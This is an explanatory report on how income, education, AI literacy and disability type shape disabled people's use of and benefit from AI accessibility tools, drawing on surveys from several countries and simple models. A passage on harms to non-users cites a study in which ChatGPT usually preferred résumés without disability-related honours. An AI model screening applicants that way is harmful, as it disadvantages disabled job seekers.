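# Unequal access to AI tools among disabled people: income, AI literacy and who benefits

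## What AI-based access is and how it can be unequal

AI-based access is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to do something that a disability would otherwise make hard or impossible. For example, a blind person can point a phone at a printed page and hear the text, and a deaf person can follow a meeting through software-generated live captions. How much a person benefits depends on the tool, but also on their money, education, language and type of disability, and on whether other people are around to help.

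Many things have to be in place before AI can help someone read a medicine label. Suppose a blind man wants to know whether a bottle holds his blood pressure tablets or his painkillers. He needs a phone with a camera and, for most services, an internet connection. Be My AI, an app that describes photographs to blind and low-vision people, does not work offline, and an unstable connection slows its answers, according to *Using Be My AI*, a help page from Be My Eyes, the company that runs the app. He also has to know that the app exists and photograph the label without being able to see it. The app has to work with his screen reader (software that speaks what is on a screen) and answer in a language he understands.

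Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who already used AI to describe images. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Some also had a physical disability and could not hold the camera steady. Medicine bottles are hard to photograph even with a steady hand because the text wraps around the curve. Software can help. Google's Guided vision feature talks the user through moving the camera until the object is in view. Kay (2026), in *September Android Drop*, described it as "coming soon" to phones running Android 9 or later.

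Even with a good picture, the AI can read the wrong words, and the man needs some way to notice. One survey respondent became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. Using the AI also has to be worth the effort. Nearly half the respondents said they needed two to four minutes to find out what they wanted to know about a product, and a neighbour, or a pharmacy label with a radio chip that a reader speaks aloud, might work better. Be My Eyes tells users not to scan medicines or read dosages with Be My AI, yet 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly rely on AI to read a medication label. The respondents were unusually well placed, since all of them already had AI tools and more than 80 percent had a university degree, so we learn little from their answers about people who were stopped by an earlier obstacle.

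### The main kinds of AI-based access

AI-based access includes several kinds of tools. Visual description tools tell blind and low-vision users what a camera or image shows. Automatic captions turn speech into text for deaf and hard-of-hearing people without a human captioner. Dictation writes down what a user says, while voice control carries out spoken commands. Both serve people who cannot easily use a keyboard or touchscreen. Text simplification and summaries help people who find dense text hard to read, including people with dyslexia or an intellectual disability.

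Help with writing and planning comes mostly from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, speech or code on request, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan*, a 2025 submission to the US government, cites studies in which blind people use it for mentally tiring tasks or advice on clothes, and people with speech disabilities use it to enter text faster or more easily on the devices that speak for them. Neurodivergent users, such as autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, report that the tools help them adjust how they speak to different audiences and manage their emotions, but sometimes make both harder.

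Most of these functions now come with an ordinary phone. In May 2026 Apple (2026) previewed updates to nearly all of them, for release later that year. Its screen reader would answer spoken questions about what is in the camera's view. Its Voice Control would accept a description such as "tap the purple folder" instead of a button's exact name, which matters when a developer has not labelled the button. A reading tool would summarise and translate complicated documents, and subtitles would appear on videos that have none. But the new Voice Control would work only in English in four countries, and the subtitles only in English in the United States and Canada. Under that plan, a deaf person in Nairobi could own the same phone as a deaf person in Toronto but not get these subtitles.

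Assistive technology, the wider category, covers any product made or used to support a disabled person's functioning, from a hearing aid to a screen reader, and much of it involves no AI. General-purpose products also count when disabled people use them this way. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 38 percent had used ChatGPT to identify products and 29 percent had used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, neither of which began as a disability product.

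### Status, literacy and the digital divide

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in income, education and occupation. It affects AI-based access most obviously through what a person can buy, but also through their schooling, their kind of job and the people they can ask for help.

Digital literacy is the ability to operate devices and online services, and to find and judge information with them. It combines separable skills. A survey used in the Netherlands for *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality* (Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues, 2017) measures operating skills (opening a downloaded file), navigation skills (choosing search words), social skills (knowing what to share) and creative skills (making something to publish). AI literacy means knowing where AI is at work, being able to use it for one's own ends, and being able to judge its output and risks.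 Someone with strong digital skills can still have weak AI literacy. For example, an experienced web user may assume an AI's answer is correct because it is fluent and sounds confident. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* includes a call for user training on this point.

Researchers call this kind of inequality the digital divide and distinguish three levels. The access divide concerns who has a device and a connection. Work on it goes back at least to *Falling Through the Net*, a 1995 US government report on "have nots" in rural and urban America.

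As more people came online, a simple split between users and non-users explained less. In *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), Hargittai argued for measuring skill, defined as the ability to find information on the web efficiently and effectively. Fifty-four randomly chosen internet users from a prosperous New Jersey county searched online for five things, including tax forms, music and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, with no time limit. All of them had internet access and most had degrees, yet only half found all five, and only 61 percent found the candidate comparison. Among those who found everything, the slowest took about twelve times as long as the fastest.

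The outcome divide concerns what people gain from being online. Wei, Teo and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualizing and Testing a Social Cognitive Model of the Digital Divide*, linked all three levels in one model, in which unequal access partly causes unequal capability, which partly causes unequal results. They tested the model on more than 4,000 students in Singapore. Good computing facilities at school raised every student's confidence with computers, but did not close the gap between students who had a computer at home and those who did not. Later writers often credit the phrase "third-level digital divide" to van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, although Wei and colleagues had used it four years earlier. The 2015 study found, in a representative Dutch sample, that people of higher status got more out of the internet, and that their advantage was in what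 they achieved with it, not in how much they used it.

Van Deursen and colleagues traced the path from skills to use to results among 1,101 Dutch internet users. People who did more of something online also reported more of the matching result, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.71, partly because the researchers scored a result as zero for anyone who never did the activity. The links with disability that they describe all ran against their prediction that disabled people would do worse. Disabled respondents had somewhat better online social skills, used the internet more for leisure and personal interests, and reported more sense of belonging from it. Disabled people who get online may well do as much there as others, or more. A larger share of disabled people may also never get online, but the survey could not test this because its sample came from an online panel.

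Researchers have long disagreed about whether such gaps close with time. According to the normalization hypothesis, prices fall, latecomers catch up and the divide shrinks. The stratification hypothesis holds that people carry their existing advantages into each new technology, which then magnifies them. Evidence can support either hypothesis, even within one country. Wu, Xue and Ma (2025), in *The Association Between the Digital Divide and Health Inequalities Among Older Adults*, found that internet access was associated with wider health inequality among older Chinese people in 2018 and with narrower inequality in 2020. The change might reflect normalization, or it might reflect who was counted, since the study excluded half of the 2018 participants because of missing answers but only about a quarter of those in 2020.

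### Why disability and low income go together

Poverty can lead to disability. People without health care, clean water or enough food face more disabling illness, and some jobs wear out or injure workers. Disability can also lead to poverty. It can shut people out of school and work and take up relatives' time, and a disabled household often has to spend more to reach the same standard of living.

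The link between disability and poverty is well established. *Poverty and disability in low- and middle-income countries* (Banks, Kuper and Polack, 2017) reviewed 150 studies that compared disabled and non-disabled people. Of these, 122 found that disability was associated with poverty, 23 found no significant link and three found the reverse. The association appeared more often among working-age adults than among older people, which is consistent with a link through employment. But 124 of the studies observed people at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether disability or poverty came first. The review also does not support the common claim that disabled people are twice as likely to be poor. Banks, Kuper and Polack note that such figures often trace back to weak evidence.

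British research separates the two directions better. Adults in the poorest fifth were two and a half times as likely to become disabled as those in the richest fifth, according to Community Care's *Adults living on low incomes are more likely to become disabled*, a trade-press report on a study by Tania Burchardt of the London School of Economics. *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing* (2024), which draws on surveys that followed the same people between 1991 and 2018, attributes part of disabled adults' disadvantage at work to disadvantages they had before they became disabled. The order matters for AI-based access because a person who loses their sight after years of low pay may start looking for a visual description tool with an old phone, no spare money and little experience of computers.

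### The chain of conditions

The medicine label suggests a simple model. To benefit from an AI tool, a person must have a device and connection (D), know of the tool (K), be able to use it (U), find that it works for them (W), and gain more from it than it costs in money, time and risk (G). The chance of benefiting is the product of these chances:

P(benefit) = P(D) × P(K | D) × P(U | D, K) × P(W | D, K, U) × P(G | D, K, U, W)

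The upright bar means "given", so P(K | D) is the chance that a person who has the device and connection knows of the tool.

The chain largely follows the three levels of the digital divide, with one addition. Researchers studying internet use could mostly assume that a web page would work for anyone who found it. Speech recognition may not work for someone with dysarthria, a condition that affects control of the muscles used in speaking, if the developers trained it on few voices like theirs. That person can have the device, the knowledge and the skill and still get no benefit, so W needs to be a separate step.

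A hypothetical example shows how the steps combine. Suppose people in one group have a 0.9 chance of passing each of five steps, while people in another have a 0.7 chance. The chances multiply, so about 59% of the first group would benefit, compared with 17% of the second. The better-off group's chance of passing any single step is less than 1.3 times the other group's, but its chance of passing all five is 3.5 times as high. If a charity gave everyone in the second group a phone and a connection, raising their chance of passing the first step from 0.7 to 1, the share who benefit would rise only from 17% to 24%.

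Disabled or poorer people are not necessarily behind at every step. A blind person may hear of a description app sooner than a sighted person and gain more from it. A group that leads by 0.9 to 0.7 at one step and trails by 0.7 to 0.9 at another comes out level across the two.

The word "given" is easy to overlook when the figures come from surveys. Suppose 70 percent of a group own a suitable phone and 70 percent know of the tool. Multiplying gives 49 percent with both, but if the people who own the phone are the same people who know of the tool, the true share is 70 percent. Poverty tends to produce this kind of overlap, because people without a good phone often also have little schooling and no one to ask. Multiplying separate survey figures would then exaggerate how many people miss out. It would also hide how many barriers each of them faces, since someone who would fail at all five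 steps gains nothing when a programme fixes one.

The model measures how many people benefit but not how much, so saving a minute counts the same as avoiding a poisoning. Its steps are fixed, although a person who gains income or confidence from one tool will find the next one easier to get. It also mostly omits help from other people. A daughter can set up the phone, and a Be My AI user who distrusts an answer can call a sighted volunteer from the same app. Half of Garg and colleagues' respondents used a remote human service at least weekly to identify products, alongside their AI tools.

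The product of the five chances also leaves out harm to people who never use the tools. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* describes a study that gave ChatGPT pairs of résumés that differed only in whether they listed disability-related honours. ChatGPT usually preferred the résumé without them, so an applicant can be harmed without ever using an AI tool. If a pharmacy closes its telephone line because most customers now have an app, a customer without the app is worse off, but the product does not change.

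## How many disabled people use AI, and how surveys measure it

In 2024, 33.9 percent of disabled Australians had used generative AI, compared with 45.6 percent of all Australian adults, according to *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025). The report is the 2025 edition of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which tracks how well people can access, afford and use the internet. The researchers asked whether people had recently used a generative AI tool, what they had used it for and whether they had paid for it.

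The survey is especially useful here because it included people who are not online. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025), a summary by members of the same team, reports that more than 5,500 adults answered the AI questions, including some who had never used the internet. Other Australian studies of AI use had recruited people online, which excludes anyone without a connection. If disabled people are offline more often, online surveys miss more disabled non-users than non-disabled ones, and the gap in AI use looks smaller than it is.

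The gap between disabled and non-disabled Australians is wider than the 12-point difference between the two figures, because the 45.6 percent includes disabled people. They make up roughly a seventh to a fifth of the population, depending on the definition. Without them, the average rises to about 48 percent and the gap to about 14 points.

Chance could account for a few points of the gap, but not all of it. In *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) counts 1,196 disabled people among the survey's 5,870 respondents. Nearly half of the respondents came from two surveys of First Nations Australians, who are about 4 percent of the population, so weighting reduces their influence on the national figures. If those figures depend mostly on the main survey of 3,065 people, the 33.9 percent is based on perhaps 600 disabled people, and the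 true figure could be about four points higher or lower.

The survey's definitions matter more than its margin of error. The researchers counted people as disabled if they reported a chronic disability, health condition or injury that restricts everyday activities, which covers a retired builder with a bad back as well as a student who has been blind from birth. They asked only about generative AI, so a deaf woman who reads automatic captions at work every day but has never opened ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The 33.9 percent figure therefore covers only chatbots and similar tools, and the use of AI for accessibility may be more common than that among some groups.

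The measured level of use is also out of date. The interviews took place between February 2024 and May 2025, according to AIHW, and use has been growing fast. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reported from the South Korean government's 2025 survey of internet use that the share of people who had used generative AI rose by 11.2 percentage points in a year, to 44.5 percent. Australian rates have probably risen too, but it is harder to guess whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

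Some of the gap may reflect lower interest. *What research tells us about digital inclusion for people with disability*, a summary by the digital inclusion charity Good Things Australia, reports that 21 percent of disabled Australians were excited to learn about and use AI, compared with 32 percent of the public. The figure was 29 percent for disabled men and 16 percent for disabled women. But these answers do not show that disabled people stay away from AI by free choice, because some may have lost interest after trying a tool that did not work with their screen reader.

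### Getting online comes first

Most AI tools need an internet connection, so disabled people who are offline cannot use them. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部, 2025) surveyed 4,020 disabled people in November 2024 for *113年身心障礙者數位近用現況與需求調查報告及摘要*, a report on their digital access and needs. Only 54.1 percent used the internet, compared with 87.6 percent of the general population aged 12 and over.

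These figures show how an online survey could miss a gap in AI use. If half of Taiwan's disabled internet users and half of its other internet users used AI, an online survey would find a rate of 50 percent both among disabled people and overall. With offline people included, the true rates would be 27 percent for disabled people and 44 percent for everyone.

The share of disabled people online has stayed at 54.9 percent since 2021, even though the share of their homes with a connection has risen from 75 to 79 percent. Many disabled people evidently live in a connected home but do not go online themselves. Those who stayed offline mostly said the reason was their physical condition or being too old or too young, and only 3.4 percent of them wanted to take a course. About 45 percent lived with a relative who could get online information or services for them. Relatives may also use AI on a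 disabled person's behalf. If a son photographs a letter and reads his mother the AI's summary, a survey that asks only about her own use would count her as a non-user.

The 54.1 percent figure is probably too high for disabled people as a whole, because the ministry included people with intellectual disabilities, chronic mental illness and autism only if their condition was officially classed as mild.

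Disabled people who got online used the internet for fewer things. They were within 8 percentage points of other internet users on messaging, video and online reading, but more than 20 points behind on looking up information, online banking, cloud storage and mobile payment. About half had searched for health information, compared with 70.5 percent of internet users in general. The Dutch survey by van Deursen and colleagues found no such gap, perhaps because it used an online panel, whose members are likely to be comfortable with the internet.

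South Korea surveys the digital gap every year, but its headline figure is hard to apply to disabled people. DigitalToday reported that in 2025 the "level of information access" among digitally vulnerable groups was 77.9 percent of the general public's, the fifth yearly rise in a row. This figure is a score relative to the public, not the percentage of people who were online. It also combines disabled people with other groups, such as older people and people on low incomes, so it could rise even if disabled people's access did not improve.

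The Korean survey is more informative about differences among disabled people. *장애인의 디지털 기기 사용 역량과 디지털 기기 이용 태도가 일상생활만족도에 미치는 영향* (2025), a study of digital skills and life satisfaction, uses the 2023 answers of 1,388 disabled Koreans aged 20 to 59. Younger people, better-educated people and people with milder disabilities had stronger digital skills and a more positive attitude to digital devices. In the general population, younger and better-educated people also tend to use AI more.

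### AI use by income and education

Hegarty and colleagues report that 62.2 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in the Australian survey had used generative AI, compared with 20.6 percent of people who had not finished high school. This gap of about 42 points is three times the gap between disabled and non-disabled people. Only 4.2 percent of people who left school in Year 10, at around age 16, had used it. That is lower than the 10.6 percent among people aged 75 and over, so the Year 10 group was probably either very small or very old. By occupation, 67.9 percent of professionals had used generative AI, compared with 31.8 percent of labourers.

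In the United States, AI use also rises with income and education. The US Census Bureau asked about AI in June 2025 in its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, a short online survey on current topics. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) analysed the answers of 7,209 adults. In households with incomes below about $25,000, 39 percent used AI, compared with 76 percent in households with incomes of $150,000 or more. Among people who had not gone to college, 42 percent used it, compared with 80 percent of people with a graduate degree.

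Income, education and age are related, so Ford and Ford also used a regression to estimate the difference associated with each one while holding the others constant. People with a bachelor's degree were 29 percentage points more likely to use AI than people who had not gone to college. The difference shrank to about 15 points among people alike in age, income, sex, race, place and whether they worked from home, so about half of it was associated with those other characteristics. Among people who already used AI, the number of purposes they used it for still varied with education and age, but little with income. Money may matter more for starting to use AI than for finding further uses, at least for the everyday purposes the Census Bureau listed.

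Ford and Ford did not include disability in their regression, and the Census Bureau's question would make disabled people's own AI use hard to measure. According to USAFacts, in *How many Americans are using AI*, the question asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. A disabled father who has never used AI counts as living in an AI-using household if his daughter uses ChatGPT for homework, but he would count as a non-user if he lived alone. Household figures could therefore understate or exaggerate the gap between disabled and non-disabled people, depending on whom disabled people live with.

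A later round of the same survey asked individuals, but only about work. About 55 percent of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks on the job, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which covers March 2026. This figure excludes people without jobs, and disabled people are much more likely than others to be jobless.

The income gap in AI use may be closing. The *AI Adoption Report* (2025) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, compares American surveys from April and August 2025. In August, 53 percent of people with incomes under $30,000 never used AI in their personal lives, compared with 32 percent of people with incomes of $100,000 or more. But since April, use had grown by 15 points in the lower income group and 6 points in the higher one. That fits the normalization hypothesis, in which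 latecomers catch up. The evidence is thin, though, because NORC interviewed only 1,121 adults in August. Each income band probably held a few hundred people, so part of the difference in growth could be chance.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) ran the largest of the recent surveys, with usable answers from 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59 percent had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with only 8 percent of people aged 85 or over. DSIT sent paper questionnaires to some homes, including those in the most deprived areas, which helped it reach people who would not answer online, but only about one in five of the adults it approached took part.

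DSIT also found that 59 percent of disabled adults said they could do most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82 percent of non-disabled adults. It counted people as disabled if they had a physical or mental condition lasting a year or more that reduced their ability to carry out day-to-day activities. Someone whose diabetes does not limit their daily activities would not count. A looser definition that included such people would probably narrow the gap.

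### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

An American survey seems to contradict all this, finding that disabled and non-disabled people used AI in much the same way. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled adults between July and October 2025. The questions were in plain language, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Of those with jobs, 68 percent used AI at work, with no major difference by disability. Fifty-eight percent of disabled and 64 percent of non-disabled participants used it for taking notes and writing. More disabled than non-disabled participants used visual description tools (44 percent compared with 26), and slightly more used captions (43 percent compared with 39).

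The contrast arises mainly because AFB surveyed only people who already used AI at least occasionally. The survey therefore cannot show how common AI use is among disabled people. It can only compare what disabled and non-disabled users do with AI. Everyone in the sample had already passed the early steps in the chain of conditions.

A rough calculation shows why both findings can be true. Suppose 34 percent of disabled people and 48 percent of non-disabled people use AI, as in Australia, and 58 percent of disabled users and 64 percent of non-disabled users write with it, as in the AFB survey. Then about 20 percent of all disabled people and 31 percent of all non-disabled people write with AI. The gap is 6 points among users but 11 points in the whole population. The two surveys define AI differently, so these numbers are only an illustration.

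AFB's definition was much broader than the Australian one. It described AI as "technology that can think, learn, and make decisions on its own" and included voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which 88 percent of participants used. Someone who uses AI only to ask Alexa for the weather would qualify for the AFB survey but would probably count as a non-user in the Australian one.

The participants were also far better educated than most people. Forty percent had a master's degree or a doctorate, and another 32 percent had a bachelor's degree. AI users are better educated than average, but by our calculation from Ford and Ford's figures, only about 22 percent of people in AI-using American households have a graduate degree. The AFB survey's requirement that participants use AI therefore explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest must come from who heard about the survey and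 chose to answer.

The employment figures show the same thing. Of the 1,735 participants, 1,462 (84 percent) were employed. Silverman and colleagues don't report a separate figure for disabled participants, but even if all 665 non-disabled participants had jobs, the other 797 employed participants would have been disabled. At least 74 percent of disabled participants were therefore employed, compared with fewer than half of working-age disabled Americans. Many workplaces provide a computer, AI software and colleagues who know how to use it, which could remove much of the difference that disability makes elsewhere.

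The same method does not work for education, because the non-disabled participants could have held nearly all the advanced degrees. The participant table also has no row for income, so readers cannot tell from it whether disabled participants were poorer than non-disabled ones, or whether poorer disabled users did less with AI. Finding that disabled and non-disabled lawyers use AI in similar ways would not show that disabled cleaners use it as much.

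Disabled people can still differ from everyone else in a survey restricted to users. Taiwan's ministry also compared only people who were already online when it asked what they did there, and disabled users trailed by more than 20 points on several activities. That comparison covered internet activities rather than AI use, but it suggests that AFB's two groups looked alike partly because of education and jobs, and not just because the survey was restricted to users.

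### Differences between disability types

Averages for "disabled people" depend heavily on which disabilities the sample includes. AFB is an organisation for blind people, and about a third of its disabled participants (368 people) were blind or had low vision. If, for example, 90 percent of them used visual description tools and 20 percent of the other disabled participants did, the average would be 44 percent, the figure that Silverman and colleagues report. With the same rates of use, a disabled sample in which only a tenth were blind or had low vision would average 27 percent, almost the same as non-disabled people. The 44 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all disabled Americans who use these tools.

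Blind and low-vision participants also did more with voice assistants than sighted participants. Among those who used a voice assistant, 82 percent of blind and low-vision participants dictated messages, compared with 54 percent of sighted participants, and 69 percent used it for news or weather, compared with 43 percent. A blind person may gain more from speaking a command, since the alternative is finding the right button with a screen reader. Blind users were also somewhat more likely than sighted users to call AI extremely helpful for notes and writing (55 percent compared with 47).

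Some other groups in the AFB sample were too small for reliable estimates. It included 88 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, 31 people with speech disabilities and nine with intellectual disabilities. In a group of nine, one changed answer moves the result by 11 percentage points. People with intellectual disabilities might benefit greatly from text simplification, but the survey provides almost no information about how many of them use it. The largest groups were people with chronic health conditions (524) and mental health conditions (460), and participants could choose more than one type. Many people with these conditions can use a phone or computer in the usual way, so including them would tend to make disabled and non-disabled users look more alike.

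Taiwan's survey covered 14 official categories of disability. People with mild autism had the best access to digital technology, while people with hearing disabilities and people with multiple disabilities had some of the worst. Deaf people can read web pages as well as anyone, so age is a likely explanation for the hearing result. Hearing loss is most common among old people, who are often offline whether or not they can hear, while people with an autism diagnosis tend to be young. If age is the reason, the result doesn't show that deafness keeps people offline.

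### Separating disability from age, education and income

Comparing disabled and non-disabled people raises the same problem, because disabled people are on average older, poorer and less educated. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a standard way to deal with this. It splits the gap between two groups into a part that comes from differences in characteristics such as age, income and education, and a part that remains between people with the same characteristics.

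Suppose we sort people by education. Let sN(e) be the share of non-disabled people with education level e, and rN(e) the share of those people who use AI. Let sD(e) and rD(e) be the same shares for disabled people. Adding up over all levels of education gives:

Gap = Σ [sN(e) − sD(e)] × rN(e) + Σ sD(e) × [rN(e) − rD(e)]

The sum before the plus sign, called the explained part, is the gap that would exist if disabled people used AI as much as non-disabled people with the same education. The sum after the plus sign is the unexplained part, which comes from different rates of use at the same level of education.

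As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of more-educated people and 25 percent of less-educated people use AI, whether or not they are disabled. Also suppose less-educated people make up 60 percent of the non-disabled group and 80 percent of the disabled group.

| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| More educated (60% use AI) | 40% of the group | 20% of the group |
| Less educated (25% use AI) | 60% of the group | 80% of the group |
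| Overall use of AI | 39% | 32% |

Differences in education explain the whole 7-point gap in AI use between disabled people and others. At each level of education, disabled people use AI as often as others do.

Now suppose instead that disabled people use AI less even at the same level of education, with 50 percent of the more educated and 20 percent of the less educated using it. Their overall rate falls to 26 percent and the gap grows to 13 points. The formula attributes 7 of these points to education and leaves 6 unexplained. This split depends partly on which group's rates of use are applied to the difference in education. The formula uses the non-disabled group's rates. With the disabled group's rates, education would explain 6 points and leave 7 unexplained. Both splits are valid, and a careful study reports both.

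To account for several characteristics at once, researchers usually run a regression like Ford and Ford's separately for each group and use the results in place of the simple rates. Ford and Ford have no variable for disability, so they cannot split the gap between disabled and non-disabled Americans this way. The Australian data come closer, because Thomas and colleagues' website shows generative AI use by disability and lets visitors apply one further filter, such as income or education. Visitors could compare disabled and non-disabled graduates, for example, but could not also limit the comparison to graduates of the same age. The site also hides results for groups with too few people.

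Age may explain more of the Australian gap than anything else. About 13 percent of Australians over 65 had used generative AI. Since about a fifth of adults are over 65, the rate among younger adults must have been about 54 percent. Disability becomes much more common with age. If the share of people over 65 is assumed to be 20 points higher among disabled adults than among other adults, age would produce a gap of 0.20 × (54 − 13), or about 8 points, which is more than half of the 14-point gap. A large gap could therefore appear even if younger disabled people used AI as much as other younger people.

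If age does explain most of the gap, disability is not the cause of that part, because disability does not affect age. But disability can reduce a person's education and income. For example, a girl who goes blind at six might attend a school with no braille textbooks, leave at 16 without qualifications, and at 40 have a badly paid job and never have used AI. The decomposition would count her lower use as "explained by education", even though she would probably have stayed in school if she had been able to see, or if the school had taught her properly. A man who left school at 16 and lost his sight at 50 would look the same in the data, although disability had nothing to do with his schooling.

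British research on disability and low income suggests that both cases are common. Adjusting for education therefore understates the effect of disability on people like the girl, while not adjusting overstates it for people like the man. Income is even harder to adjust for, because it can fall quickly once a person becomes disabled, even late in life.

The unexplained part is also hard to interpret. It may include tools that do not work with a screen reader or cannot recognize a person's speech, but it also includes everything the researchers did not measure, such as living alone or having no friends who use AI. Some people may also need AI less because a relative or a paid assistant already helps them.

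The split is still useful for deciding how to help. If most of the gap between disabled and non-disabled people of the same age is associated with education, courses and patient teaching may help more than a new feature in an app. If most of it remains among people with the same education, the tools themselves deserve a closer look. Working out how much of the gap disability caused also requires knowing how old people were when they became disabled.

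## What AI-based access costs and who pays

Many of the AI tools that disabled people use are free. Be My Eyes charges blind users nothing for Be My AI, and Microsoft gives away Seeing AI, an app that reads text aloud and describes scenes. Captions and dictation come with most phones. But users of free apps still need a phone and usually an internet connection, and anyone who needs more than a chatbot's free version has to pay for a subscription.

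### Connection and devices

A technology minister told Parliament in March 2026 that 17 percent of people in UK households with incomes below £10,400 a year had no internet at home, compared with 1 percent in households on £26,000 or more (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, 2026). Many connected households struggle to pay for their internet. Yates (2026), in a briefing for the UK's Digital Inclusion Action Plan, reports that 19 percent of them spend more than 3 percent of their income on it.

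Families with disabled children seem to find internet access especially hard to afford. For *Digitally Excluded* (2026), Family Fund, a charity that gives grants to low-income families raising disabled or seriously ill children, surveyed about 660 of these families in January 2026. Fifty-seven percent found their internet service difficult to afford, and 32 percent of parents had limited their own internet use because of the cost.

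Parents often kept the child's internet connection and cut other spending. One parent of twins had bought gigabit broadband because the twins' communication devices needed a stable connection, though it was hard to afford on carer's allowance. Only 9 percent of the families relied mainly on mobile data, slightly more than the 7 percent of all UK households that Yates reports have only mobile data. One of these parents said the data ran out quickly and left the family offline for a week or more.

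Devices were a bigger problem than these connection figures suggest. Twenty-nine percent of parents had no device that met their own needs, and 24 percent said their disabled child had no suitable device. Some children break tablets often, and 63 percent of parents said it would be very difficult or impossible to pay for a repair or replacement. A donated tablet may not help, because 45 percent of families said their child needed a specific device or model. Kinross's *U.K. families with disabled kids are drowning in debt* reports on an earlier Family Fund survey in which 87 percent of parents had no savings. When a family can't pay to fix a broken tablet, the child can lose access to every app on it.

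The survey represents a narrow group. Family Fund invited 14,418 households that had received its grants in the second half of 2025, and fewer than 5 percent replied. Parents with money worries may have been more willing to answer. But Family Fund made more than 19,000 grants for digital items in the year to March 2026, so some respondents may have been better equipped than equally poor families who never applied. The survey had no comparison group of low-income families without disabled children, so we can't separate the effects of disability from those of low income. It asked about devices and the internet in general, not about AI.

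Disabled Australians have an internet affordability score of 57.2 out of 100, according to Good Things Australia, compared with the national score of 70.3 that Thomas and colleagues report. The score depends on the share of household income a good, reliable connection would take up, and a higher score means it is more affordable. It comes from the same national survey of adults as the Australian figures on AI use. Since the national score includes disabled people, the gap between disabled and non-disabled Australians is probably 15 or 16 points, rather than 13.

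Among disabled Australians, 14.3 percent rely on a mobile connection alone, compared with almost one in ten of all Australians. In Good Things Australia's research, 21 percent of disabled people needed a new computer or smartphone but could not afford one, compared with 11 percent nationally. Among disabled people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, the figure was 36 percent.

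Most chatbots can run on an old phone because the processing happens on the chatbot company's servers. Some newer AI features run on the phone itself and need recent hardware. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, does not work on any iPhone older than the iPhone 15 Pro, which came out in 2023. Its writing tools are free, but anyone without a suitable phone has to buy one first.

Specialist hardware can cost much more. Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale in 2023 at $299, and eye-controlled communication aids can cost thousands. Several parents told Family Fund they could not afford communication software for their children.

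### A monthly budget

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month, and its main rivals set similar prices for their standard subscriptions. That is cheap compared with skilled human help. *Access to Work* (2025), the British government's guide for staff who run a grant scheme for disabled workers, lists rates of £78 to £120 an hour for a speech-to-text reporter, who types out speech live for deaf people. One hour costs as much as four to six months of a £20 monthly subscription, though this comparison does not account for how well the software does the job.

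£20 a month is a lot for someone on a low income. Suppose a disabled person in the UK pays £30 a month for broadband and £10 for a mobile plan, and keeps a £360 phone for three years (£10 a month). They might add a £20 AI subscription and a £300 pair of camera glasses, also kept for three years. These are round figures, not any company's current prices.

The table compares these costs with a monthly benefit and a monthly wage. The benefit is the standard daily living rate of Personal Independence Payment, the UK's main disability benefit for working-age adults, at about £330. The wage is roughly the median for full-time workers before tax, about £3,300.

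| What the person has | Monthly cost | Share of the benefit | Share of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and mobile plan, free AI tools | £20 | 6% | 0.6% |
| The same, with home broadband | £50 | 15% | 1.5% |
| The same, with an AI subscription | £70 | 21% | 2.1% |
| The same, with camera glasses | £78 | 24% | 2.4% |

The 21 percent is a share of the benefit alone, and the person may also have wages or other benefits. Most non-disabled people also buy a phone and broadband, so only the subscription and the glasses are extra costs of disability here. Together these take up about 9 percent of the benefit.

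The subscription makes up £20 of the £70 a month, so with a good free chatbot this person would still have to pay £50 for the phone and connection. On an income of £10,400 a year, the broadband and mobile plan alone would take up 4.6 percent, well above the 3 percent mark Yates uses. Cheaper broadband might therefore help the poorest disabled people more than cheaper AI. UK broadband companies already offer reduced "social tariffs" to people on certain benefits, and Family Fund wants a national one that also covers mobile data.

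### The extra cost of disability

These shares make disabled households look better off than they are, because a disabled household usually needs more money for the same standard of living. It may need more heating, special food, taxis or paid help. In the Family Fund survey, 94 percent of families said they spent more on everyday necessities because of their child's disability.

Economists often estimate the extra cost of disability by comparing living standards rather than asking people what they spend because of a disability. People may not know what they would have spent otherwise, and those who are too poor to buy what they need report low costs. Asghar Zaidi and Tania Burchardt compared living standards using British data in 2005.

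The researcher counts the things each household can afford, such as savings, a holiday or replacing broken furniture, and uses a regression to relate this score to income and disability:

S = a + b × ln(Y) + c × D

S is the standard of living, Y is income and ln is the natural logarithm, used because an extra pound makes less difference to a richer household. D is 1 if someone in the household is disabled and 0 if not. b measures how much S rises with income. c is the difference in S between disabled households and other households on the same income, and is normally negative because disabled households tend to have a lower standard of living. Real studies also adjust for other factors, such as the number of children.

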